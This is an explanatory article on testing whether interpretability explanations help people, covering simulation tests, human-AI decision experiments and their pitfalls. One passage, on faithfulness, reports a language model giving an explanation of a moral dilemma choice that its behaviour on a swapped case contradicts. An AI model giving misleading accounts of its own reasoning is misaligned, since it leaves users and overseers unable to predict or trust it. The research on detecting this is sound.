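# Testing whether interpretability methods help people: simulation tests and human-AI team experiments

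## What interpretability evaluation with people tries to establish

Interpretability research produces methods for explaining why AI models behave as they do. Because the explanations are meant for people, researchers can test a method by giving people its explanations and measuring whether they get better at a task. In a simulation test, the task is to predict the model's output. In a human-AI team experiment, the task is to make a decision, such as a diagnosis, with the model's advice.

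A simulation test might use a model that decides on loan applications. A participant sees an application from someone who earns $5,000 a month, the model's decision to approve it, and a bar chart in which a clean credit history and the income both count towards approval. The experimenter then asks what the model would have decided if the income had been $3,000 and everything else the same, and runs the model on the altered application to get the right answer. If participants with the chart are right more often than participants who saw only the application and the decision, they learned something about the model from the chart, and the difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain. They may well learn little, because the income bar shows how much $5,000 contributed but not how far the income can fall before the model refuses the application.

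The same screen can also be used to ask people whether the bank should lend. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each accepted or rejected eight loan requests. The correct answer was the outcome recorded in the dataset, regardless of what the model had predicted. One group saw only the applications. Another also saw a model's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy on test data (about 83%). Four more groups saw all of this plus an explanation.

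Human-AI team experiments can show two kinds of success. Human augmentation means the team performs better than the human alone. Complementary performance, which some authors call synergy, means the team performs better than both the human alone and the AI alone. If people score 60% unaided, the model scores 80% and the two together score 75%, the team shows augmentation but not complementary performance. To attribute any of the improvement to the explanation, the experiment also needs a comparison group that sees the model's prediction without the explanation.

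### Kinds of explanation

Cau and Spano's four explanations cover much of what researchers have offered to non-specialists. One was a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. They computed it with SHAP, a method from game theory that credits a feature with the average change in output when it is added to different combinations of the other features. Suppose a model gives the average loan applicant a 65% chance of approval and one particular applicant 80%. That applicant's SHAP scores add up to the 15-point difference, for example +20 for credit history, +5 for income and −10 for loan size. LIME, the other well-known attribution method, fits a simple linear model that imitates the target model (the model being explained) near the original input. It generates inputs close to the original, records the target model's output for each, and fits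 the linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the scores (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*).

A second group saw an example-based explanation, which consisted of the three most similar applications in the training data and the model's decision on each. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a medical example, in which a model classifies a tumour as malignant because it looks a lot like certain other tumours. The remaining groups saw either an if-then rule that nearly always yields the model's decision or three altered applications on which the decision flips. The altered applications are called counterfactual explanations. They are easy to confuse with counterfactual simulation, in which participants have to work out the altered case themselves.

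Language models can also explain their answers in words. A model asked whether a patient has heart disease may answer yes and cite the patient's chest pain and age. Such a self-explanation can come before the answer, as a chain of thought, or after it, post hoc. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a way to check these explanations with two patients who differ only in age. If the model's diagnosis differs between them, age affected it, and the explanation should have mentioned age.

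Other tools read the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output, instead of its words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns activations into readable text. While the language model Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the tool produced text about the rhyme word "rabbit" before the model had reached the end of the line. Anthropic warns that these texts can be wrong, and that some mention details that never appeared in the model's input.

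### Why anyone needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, supplied most of the vocabulary for testing interpretability methods. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms to a human". Under that definition, calling a method interpretable is a claim about people that researchers can test. They complained that few researchers did so, and that the usual approaches relied on "you'll know it when you see it". Some researchers showed that a system was useful in some application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, and optimised within that class.

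Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that a system needs explaining when the formal statement of its problem is incomplete. A bank may want a fair loan model but be unable to write down everything it means by fair, so it may protect the groups it has thought of and miss a bias that nobody considered. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. Postal code sorting, by contrast, does not need explaining, either because errors do little harm or because people already trust the system after long use. Incompleteness is different from uncertainty, which can be quantified. Engineers can estimate how unsure they are of a missile's position, but they cannot do the same for a consideration left out of the problem.

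Lipton had made a similar argument the year before, using the example of a model trained to predict death from pneumonia. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk, which was correct in the records because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, it would have withdrawn the care that made the prediction true. An account of what the model had learned could reveal this problem, which accuracy on past records could not, but only if someone read the account, noticed the line about asthma and knew enough medicine to object. The argument from incompleteness therefore shows why explanations might help, but not whether a given explanation does.

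### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests into three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For a loan model, a lawyer could look for discrimination in a bank's decisions, with and without explanations. Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, though more will take part if the task is shortened. Success is strong evidence because the experiment measures how well people do the task the system was built for. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted to compare the results with a demanding baseline, namely how much an explanation written by another human helps with the same task.

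In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) again call for this kind of evidence. They propose judging interpretability work by the decisions people make because of it and would not have made otherwise. They exempt exploratory research, which seems right. Methods whose developers claim they help people do need such evidence, in line with Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the evaluation should match the claim.

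Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but simplifies the task. Participants don't need to be experts, so the experiment can be cheaper and larger, and the experimenter can control conditions that couldn't be controlled in a workplace. It suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand under severe time pressure. Asking members of the public about the $3,000 income is an example of this kind of evaluation.

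Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no participants. It uses a formal score as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as the number of features the explanation mentions, where fewer is better. This kind of evaluation costs the least, and it suits methods too immature to justify an experiment and cases where experimenting on people would be unethical. But a low feature count is meaningful only if someone has shown, with people, that short explanations work better. Anthropic's activation reader is scored this way. A second model tries to reconstruct the original activations from the reader's text, and a closer match earns a better score, but the score doesn't measure whether a person learns anything from the text.

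The meanings of the labels have since shifted. Madsen and colleagues use "functionally-grounded" to mean that an explanation accurately reflects the model, which is only one of the things a formal score might measure. The taxonomy is still in use in 2026, sometimes loosely. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for examining explanations, places its evaluation closest to the application-grounded level because domain experts interpreted explanations on a real dataset. The 2017 standard would also have required the experts to do a job and the experimenter to score how well they did it.

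### Three tasks for participants

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested three tasks for the human-grounded level. In binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, an explanation and the output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a desired output instead.

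Forced choice is simple to run, but it measures which explanations people prefer. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared five explanation methods and found that participants' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them simulate the model. Similarly, Cau and Spano found in 2025 that participants had more trouble understanding counterfactual explanations but made more accurate loan decisions with them.

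Later experimenters mostly reversed the original counterfactual task by fixing the altered input and asking for the output, as with the $3,000 income. Doshi-Velez and Kim's version would start from a refused applicant and ask what would get the loan approved. More than one answer can be right, since a higher income or a smaller loan might be enough. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) stayed close to this version by asking participants how to alter an input so that a badly wrong prediction became a reasonable one. The task was impossible without the explanation, so only people who had it attempted the task, and the study could not measure a simulatability gain on it.

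*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) had a control group. Its 173 participants guessed how a model would classify a review and then edited the review to lower the model's confidence. None of the explanations improved the guesses. Some explanations of the model as a whole, such as the word weights of a simple linear classifier, helped people lower its confidence. It seems that people can learn which edits change a model's output without getting better at predicting that output.

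### Stepping through a model and predicting it

The term "simulatability" is older than these tasks, and Lipton used it in a stricter sense. For Lipton, a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the output. A loan model that checks credit history, then income, then stops would qualify. Whether a model qualifies depends more on its size than its type. Lipton concluded that linear models and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree's size is also ambiguous, because the whole tree may be enormous while the path to any one decision is short.

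A forum post, *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, objects that a model a human can step through must be at human level or below. That is too strong, since a clerk can add up a scoring rule that predicts loan default better than the clerk's own judgement does. A simpler problem is that large neural networks involve too much arithmetic for anyone to step through.

Predicting a model's outputs is less demanding than working through its computation. Participants don't have to reproduce any of the steps and may use any rule of thumb that works, so the test applies to models of any size. Madsen and colleagues treat simulatability as another name for human-grounded evaluation, and most experimenters now use the term to mean how well an observer can predict the target model. Under this looser definition, someone who knows that banks dislike unpaid debts will score fairly well on a loan model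 without any explanation. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helped until the experimenter subtracts the score people get without one.

### The matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted results at one level to inform the others. They asked which formal scores suit which real applications, what a simplified task must keep from the real one, and what a formal score must capture to agree with human performance. In the bank example, shorter explanations would get a better score, lay people would predict the model better from them, and loan officers who used them would make fewer bad loans. Each step is an empirical claim that might be false.

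*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* proposes a large matrix for comparing interpretability methods across tasks. Each row is a real task and each column is a method. Each cell records how well the method worked for the task, such as how well a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States. Matrix factorisation approximates the cell for task *i* and method *j* by the product *u<sub>i</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>*, where *u<sub>i</sub>* and *v<sub>j</sub>* are short lists of numbers estimated from the cells already filled. If short lists are enough to approximate the cells well, a few hidden factors determine which methods suit which tasks. Someone with a new task could then measure a few cells in its row and predict the rest, much as an online shop predicts a customer's tastes from a few purchases.

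They also guessed which factors might matter. The task factors they listed were whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model, how much time there is, how expert the user is, and where the problem statement is incomplete. The method factors were the number and form of the basic units in an explanation and how these units fit together. Cheap human-grounded experiments could vary these factors one at a time.

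Doshi-Velez and Kim conceded that filling the cells would be expensive, because each one needs an experiment in a real application. Practitioners still choose their methods without much guidance of this kind. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 70.6% had used feature attribution, in 16 varieties. Asked why they chose a method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation and 47.1% cited popularity, compared with 29.4% who cited rigorous research. The sample is small, but user studies are still rare in machine-learning papers, so most respondents probably had little else to go by.

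### Faithfulness and usefulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the target model's output. Usefulness depends on what a person can do with the explanation, and an explanation can have either quality without the other. A printout of every weight in a neural network is entirely faithful but would help nobody with the loan question. Mayne and colleagues give an example of an explanation that is clear but unfaithful. They presented the language model GPT-5.2 with a dilemma in which staying on course kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would have predicted that the model would also stay on course with the sexes swapped, but it swerved.

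*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes plausibility, which is how persuasive an explanation is, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's decision process. Researchers cannot observe that process directly, so they assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions vary with the task and the model. Mayne and colleagues respond by testing faithfulness through prediction, since a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. This ties faithfulness more closely to usefulness, but a faithful explanation can still be unhelpful. "Approved because of a clean credit history" may be true and still leave the reader unable to predict the decision for an applicant with a lower income. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls an input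 unsimulatable when the explanation doesn't let a reader infer the model's output on it. Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise hold that faithfulness is necessary in most cases but not sufficient, since a correct explanation can be too coarse to be informative.

Sometimes a person uses a model to learn about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that scientists look for the causes behind a phenomenon, but a faithful explanation gives them a description of what the model computes. Similarly, a loan officer who learns that a model relies on income still doesn't know whether income is what makes people repay.

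Explanations can help people in different ways, even with a single model. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices. Participants saw the AI's estimate, and those who also saw the ranges of feature values that would change it came closer to the true price than those given no explanation. When participants then predicted the AI's estimates for other houses, no type of explanation made a significant difference. Röber and colleagues count both results as evidence about model understanding, but closeness to the true price measures how well people value houses with help, which can improve without their learning how the AI arrives at its estimate.

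## Choosing what to measure: predicting the model, catching its errors or deciding better

People can also learn to predict a model without making better decisions, the opposite of what Röber and colleagues found. Researchers testing an explanation method therefore have to decide which outcome to measure. A loan officer who reads explanations might learn to predict which applications the model approves, notice which approvals are mistakes, or lend to more people who repay.

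Two older sets of experiments give reasons to doubt that measuring how well people predict a model also shows how well they catch its errors or make decisions with it. These abilities seem linked because someone who knows how a model behaves should know where it goes wrong, and so should overrule it at the right moments. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which tests explanations of language models by counterfactual simulation, still relates such tests to the wider goal of understanding when a model is likely to be correct.

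### The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and the final version of the study came out in 2021. The participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. The simpler version used two features:

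price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A more complex version kept these numbers and added coefficients for six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Both versions explained 82% of the variation in prices.

The first experiment had a 2 × 2 design. Participants got either the two-feature or the eight-feature model, and they either saw its coefficients or saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. For all but one of the apartments, the two models gave the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the screen presented the model. A fifth group worked without a model.

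The 1,250 participants practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. Simulation error is |*m* − *u<sub>m</sub>*|, where *m* is the model's prediction and *u<sub>m</sub>* is the participant's guess of it. Deviation is |*m* − *u<sub>a</sub>*|, where *u<sub>a</sub>* is the participant's own estimate. If a participant guesses that the model will predict $1.1 million, the model predicts $1.2 million, and the participant then estimates the price at $1.4 million, the simulation error is $100,000 and the deviation is $200,000.

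On the ten ordinary apartments, people who could see the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at simulating it, with an average error of $132,000, compared with $206,000 for those who saw only its predictions. Seeing the coefficients of the eight-feature model did not help. People who saw them were off by $261,000, and people who didn't were off by $239,000. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had also expected people to follow the two-feature model with visible coefficients more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden ones, but found no significant difference in deviation ($155,000 and $151,000). Following the model more closely would have made people's price estimates more accurate. The model's own average error on these apartments was under $180,000, while people who had its help were off by at least $232,000 and people without a model by $331,000.

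The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model's formula gives a price of about $1.5 million, because it adds $350,000 for each extra bathroom. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but they were confident that the model's figure was far too high. A large deviation from that figure was therefore a good sign, and people who could see the coefficients deviated less than people who could not. The other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real and had sold for $649,000, a little over half of the two-feature model's prediction. People with any model valued it less accurately than people with none, and those who saw coefficients were less accurate than those who didn't.

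A second experiment, with 750 new people and all prices divided by ten, gave much the same results. The researchers then tried another measure of how far people follow a model. Deviation cannot separate someone who moved a long way towards the model from someone who agreed with it from the start. Weight of advice can, because it compares a first estimate *u*₁, made before seeing the model's prediction, with a final estimate *u*₂:

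weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

A person who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weight is 1 if the person adopts the model's figure and 0 if they ignore it.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices on their own before seeing the model. Weight of advice averaged 0.64 for the clear two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature one, again not a significant difference. That comparison changes both visibility and the number of features, but an analysis of visibility alone, in the appendix, found a significantly higher weight of advice when people could see the coefficients. On ordinary apartments, deviation from the model's predictions was slightly higher with visible coefficients in the first experiment and slightly lower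 in the third. Visibility therefore seems to have had no large or consistent effect on how closely people followed the model when it was roughly right.

In this third experiment, visible coefficients no longer made people worse at correcting the three-bathroom price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons. One was information overload. The coefficients may have kept people from noticing the odd apartment, whereas people who had already valued it themselves had looked at it properly. The other was anchoring, in which a number people have already seen influences their estimate. In the first two experiments, people made their own estimate with their guess about the model still on the screen, and good simulators had guessed a price that was far too high.

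The fourth experiment tested this account with 800 people and the two-feature model. It dropped the guessing step, which removed that anchor. Half of the participants saw a message in red when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw coefficients valued the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, and people who didn't valued it at $1.32 million. With the message, the average in both groups was $1.27 million. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the message also reduced the gap enough that it was no longer significant.

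The harm persisted without the guessing step, so anchoring on one's own guess cannot be the whole cause. Overload fits the results better. But the researchers did not record what people looked at, and the message both redirected attention and asked people to take the odd layout into account. The results also have limited generality, because the experiment used lay people rather than estate agents and a very simple model, a linear regression. Its explanations were lists of coefficients, which are quite unlike a paragraph of reasons from a language model.

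Even so, the experiments separate outcomes that are easy to confuse. A researcher who measured only simulation error would have judged the clear two-feature model a success, while one who measured accuracy on ordinary apartments would have found little difference between the conditions. The harm appeared only on apartments where the model was badly wrong, so a test without such cases would have missed it.

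### Two rankings of the same explanations

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared a simulation task with the decision it was supposed to stand in for. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and the question for each was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them fix its accuracy at 75% and write its explanations themselves.

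There were two kinds of explanation. One showed four other plates that the AI had categorised as similar. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, which were sometimes wrong. For example, it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon. Each participant who received explanations saw both kinds, in separate blocks of twelve meals.

In the proxy task, 183 people saw the meal, its true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's decision. In the actual task, 102 other people made the decision about the meal themselves. The 18 who had no AI were right 46% of the time, the 19 who saw only the AI's recommendation 68%, and the 65 who also saw explanations 74%. Explanations therefore helped, but the results of the two tasks differed on which kind was better.

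| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision (proxy task) | 64% | 64% |
| Share who preferred this AI (proxy task) | 62% | 38% |
| Share who preferred this AI (actual task) | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right (actual task) | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong (actual task) | 63% | 48% |

People preferred and trusted the similar plates more in the proxy task and the ingredient list more in the actual task, even though the ingredient list left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. A second run of both experiments produced the same main results.

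The title of the study is a little stronger than its evidence about simulation. On accuracy, the proxy task showed a tie between the explanations, not the wrong order, and missed a difference in how well people caught errors. The reversal was in preference and trust. The difference in catching errors also rests on only 65 people and about three AI mistakes per person for each kind of explanation. The tasks differed in more than one way, since people knew the true fat content in the proxy task but had to judge it in the actual task. Still, a researcher using the proxy task to choose between the two designs would have had no objective reason to prefer either, and would have wrongly expected users to like the similar plates more.

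The table also shows that an explanation can help people catch more errors without making their decisions much more accurate overall. When the AI is right three times in four, people decide correctly about 74% of the time with the similar plates (0.75 × 78% + 0.25 × 63%) and about 73% of the time with the ingredient list. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy. Catching errors matters more when the AI makes more of them. If it were wrong half of the time and people responded to it in the same way, the figures would be about 71% and 65%.

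Buçinca and colleagues put the discrepancy down to mental effort. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI from it, but when judging a meal they can skip the explanation and accept the AI's recommendation. In a small follow-up, 11 people did the actual task while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. Talking may have made them attend to the explanations, but they were mostly graduate students and so differed from the online participants in other ways.

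### Three things a person can understand

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a theory of why the outcomes separate. They describe a decision problem with three functions. The first, *f*, gives the right answer for each input, such as whether an applicant will repay. The second, *g*, is the model, and gives its prediction. The third, *z*, marks the model's errors:

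*z*(*x*) = 1 if *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*), and 0 otherwise

People have some approximation of the task, the model and the model's errors, so "understanding" can refer to any of the three. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers with human experiments and knew of no quantitative measure of people's behaviour that fell outside these three. Simulation tests measure understanding of the model, and decision experiments measure understanding of the task. How often people rightly accept or reject the model's predictions measures their understanding of its errors.

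The definition of *z* implies that someone who can predict the model's decisions can also spot its errors if they know the right decisions. Suppose a loan officer knows the right decision on 100 past applications and can predict the model's decision on 90 of them. Because each decision is either yes or no, the officer correctly judges whether the model is right on those 90 and misjudges the other 10, so simulation accuracy and error-spotting accuracy are both 90%. If the officer does not know who will repay, they could predict every one of the model's decisions and still not know which are mistakes.

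Chen and colleagues call tasks of the first kind emulation tasks, because the model imitates a judgement people can already make, such as sorting articles by topic. They call the others discovery tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most decisions people want an AI's advice on are closer to discovery, since people who already knew the answer would not need advice.

For these tasks, Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about explanations computed from the model alone. If people cannot see the model's prediction, an explanation can help them work it out. Once they can see the prediction, an explanation cannot improve their understanding of the task or of the model's errors unless they already know something about the task. This is because such an explanation adds no information about the right answer beyond what the input and the model provide. If the prediction is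 the best answer the model can supply, a person who knows nothing about the task can only follow it. The team therefore cannot reach complementary performance without such knowledge.

In their example, an alien who reads no human language has to sort articles by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects this string of symbols with the sports category, but not whether the connection makes sense. A human reader can judge that, and can object when the model classes an article as sport because of an irrelevant word.

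### Does an explanation need prior knowledge to reveal an error?

Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to use a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000. Participants saw the prediction of an invented model and which of the two features it had supposedly relied on. For 106 of them, the researchers labelled the features A and B to hide their meaning. These participants agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real labels.

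A narrower comparison used the 70 people who believed that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. When the model predicted a high income for, say, a 24-year-old with a master's degree, they agreed 91% of the time if the explanation pointed to education and 84% if it pointed to age. Only the explanation differed, so people were checking it against their beliefs. But the effect was small, and the experiment measured how often people agreed with the model, not whether they were right to. Chen and colleagues say that the experiment does not directly validate the theorems.

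People's beliefs about a task can also be wrong. In a well-known dataset of genuine and fake hotel reviews, a model used the word "Chicago" as a clue that a review was fake. The word was informative in that dataset because paid writers had invented the fake reviews about Chicago hotels, and people who make up a stay tend to leave out finer details such as the street. A sensible reader who didn't know this might take the clue for a mistake and overrule the model.

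The apartment experiments suggest another gap in the theory. Participants presumably knew that a one-bedroom flat gains little from a third bathroom, and the coefficient of $350,000 was on the screen, yet they did worse than people without the explanation. A message about the apartment helped, even though it did not explain the model. Prior knowledge may be necessary, but people also have to use it at the right moment.

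Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider the opposite case, an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how inputs, predictions and explanations relate to the right answer. They prove that this decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is a function of the input and the prediction, which the decision-maker already has. Together, the two results show that an explanation cannot help someone who knows nothing about the task or someone who already makes perfect use of the input. It can help people in between, who know things about the task that they would otherwise fail to apply.

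In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that faithfulness to the AI's reasoning is largely irrelevant. Their example is an AI that judges whether a maze has a way through and draws the route. Finding a route is slow, but anyone can check whether the drawn one crosses a wall. Among the studies they surveyed, the five whose explanations they judged to allow verification all found complementary performance. They made that judgement after the results were known, which weakens the pattern as evidence.

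The maze example is consistent with Chen and colleagues' argument, since the person checking the route knows what counts as a valid one. But it shows that this knowledge need not be expertise or a hunch about which features matter. An easy way of checking is enough. For a loan there is usually none, because nobody can verify from an application that the applicant will repay. Even with mazes, checking a route can prove that there is a way out but not that there is none, because another route may work when the one shown crosses a wall.

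The theorems also don't show that prior knowledge is always necessary, because they cover only explanations derived from the model alone. If a display adds that the model was right on 90% of past reviews where "Chicago" was important, even the alien learns something about its errors. Chen and colleagues recommend adding this sort of information. Feedback could also teach people about the model's errors over time, as when the apartment participants saw true prices during practice. The theorems also assume that the prediction is the best answer the model can supply, which might not hold for a language model whose written reasoning reaches the right answer but whose last line gives a different one. People therefore need some source of information about the task, which is usually prior knowledge.

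### Matching the measure to the claim

Understanding the model helps most with debugging. Developers often know the right answers on their test inputs, so an account of what the model does can show them where it will fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment after they saw from the coefficients that the model overvalued bathrooms. The same coefficients misled participants on a single case, but the researchers could use them to predict a class of errors because they were looking for faults and had time.

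Teaching is a separate goal, and a test of it has to score people against the truth, because scoring their agreement with the model would count its mistakes as knowledge. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who could see the two-feature model began to give first estimates close to its predictions before they had seen those predictions, apparently because they had learned its rule of $350,000 per bathroom. The rule is useful for ordinary apartments, but someone who has learned it will also overprice the three-bathroom flat.

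Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, recommend that researchers start from a concrete use and choose the explanation methods and the test to suit it. In one of their projects, professional fraud analysts made no better decisions with explanations from LIME, SHAP or a third method than with the model's score alone. In another, on matching submitted papers to reviewers, most people who saw highlights from explanation methods believed the highlights helped, but they made worse decisions.

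It also helps to check that a task leaves room for improvement before running a decision experiment on it. Guo and colleagues compare the best average score someone could get by treating every case alike with the best they could get by making full use of the information in each case. In their example, doctors decide whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, one that finds nothing scores 0, and not doing a biopsy scores 0.5. Using hospital data, Guo and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.12, about a quarter of the lower score. If the gap had been close to zero, no explanation could have improved decisions much, and a null result would not have been evidence against the method.

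Simulation is still a valid measure of whether people can predict a model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has people and language-model judges predict a model's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its self-explanations, which is the right test for the question in its title. Larger claims require measuring the outcomes described below.

| Claim for the method | Outcome to measure | Tempting substitute, and why it falls short |
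|---|---|---|
| Debugging: developers find faults in the model | Real faults found, and errors correctly predicted on new inputs with known answers | Developers' ratings of the tool, which can be high when it finds nothing |
| Oversight: people notice when the model is wrong | Share of wrong outputs rejected and of right outputs accepted, with rare and serious errors in the test | Accuracy at predicting ordinary outputs, which can improve while people miss large errors |
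| Decision support: people decide better with the model | Correctness of final decisions, compared with people who see the prediction alone | Errors caught, since people may also reject more good advice |
| Teaching: people learn about the task from the model | Correctness on new cases after the model and its explanations are gone | Agreement with the model, which rewards people for learning its mistakes |

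## Running a simulation test with people

People can predict a model's outputs well even when explanations haven't helped them understand the model. They may know the subject, have noticed patterns in the model's outputs from a few examples, or find the answer stated in the explanation. A simulation test has to separate these effects from any real benefit of the explanations. Several later experiments started from the design in Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which some researchers were still reusing or revising in 2026.

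Hase and Bansal tested explanations of two small neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative and was right 80.93% of the time. The other used facts such as occupation and marital status to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right 83.49% of the time. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, which was required because some explanations involve probabilities. Each worked with one explanation method on one dataset, and ten returned to work with a second combination of method and dataset. Hase and Bansal dropped two people who did badly on a screening test and one who finished implausibly fast. That left 39 user tests and 2,166 responses.

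### The procedure

The forward test has four phases:

1. Participants study 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's prediction.
2. They predict the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they have. They cannot look back at the examples.
3. They return to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. They predict the model's output on the same new inputs again, still without looking back.

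The simulatability gain is the accuracy in phase 4 minus the accuracy in phase 2.

The counterfactual test has two rounds, and participants don't have to memorise anything. In the first round, they see an input, its true label, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input. They then predict the model's output on the altered version. In the second round, they see the same material plus an explanation of the model's prediction for the original input. In one example, the model had classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Participants had to predict how the model would classify "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two," which it also classified as positive.

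Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed asking participants for the edits. Hase and Bansal supplied them instead, because that is easier to do on a large scale. Supplying the edits also gives every item one right answer and a known score for guessing. However, a participant could be good at judging supplied edits without being able to find one that works.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) returned to the original task. Their 340 participants learned about models that classified wines or mushrooms by six attributes, then tried to flip a prediction by changing a single attribute. On the wine data, participants succeeded 43.6% of the time after learning from a list of weights and 26.8% after learning from a decision tree. A random edit has no fixed 50% chance of success, so these figures don't mean that participants did worse than guessing, as they would in a yes-or-no prediction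 task. The figures can be compared with each other but not with prediction accuracy.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people for a task similar to counterfactual simulation. Hase and Bansal later wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured counterfactual simulation for machine-learning models before. Slack and colleagues' participants worked through a model's calculations on one input, then judged what the output would be after a small change to one number. Among the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and reported a real effort, 77% got the altered case right for a decision tree, 62% for a logistic regression and 54% for a tiny neural network, which was not significantly better than guessing. Slack and colleagues showed people the models themselves to learn which types they can follow, while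 Hase and Bansal asked whether an explanation helps when the model is too large to follow.

### Four safeguards

Hase and Bansal made four design choices to rule out false results.

Hase and Bansal never explained the inputs they tested people on, because an explanation of an input often gives away the model's output, a problem known as leakage. Their LIME explanation of a review, for example, ended with a total such as 0.41, and a total below 0.5 meant a negative prediction. If participants had seen these totals for the test inputs, anyone who could read them would have scored close to 100% without learning anything about the model. In the forward test, participants therefore saw explanations only for the 16 study examples. In the counterfactual test, they saw an explanation of the original input, whose output they already knew.

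Before seeing any explanations, participants predicted the model correctly on 62.67% of the film reviews and 70.74% of the income records. With LIME, accuracy on the income records rose to about 82%, a gain of about 11 points. A researcher who compared that accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing would have credited LIME with a gain of 32 points.

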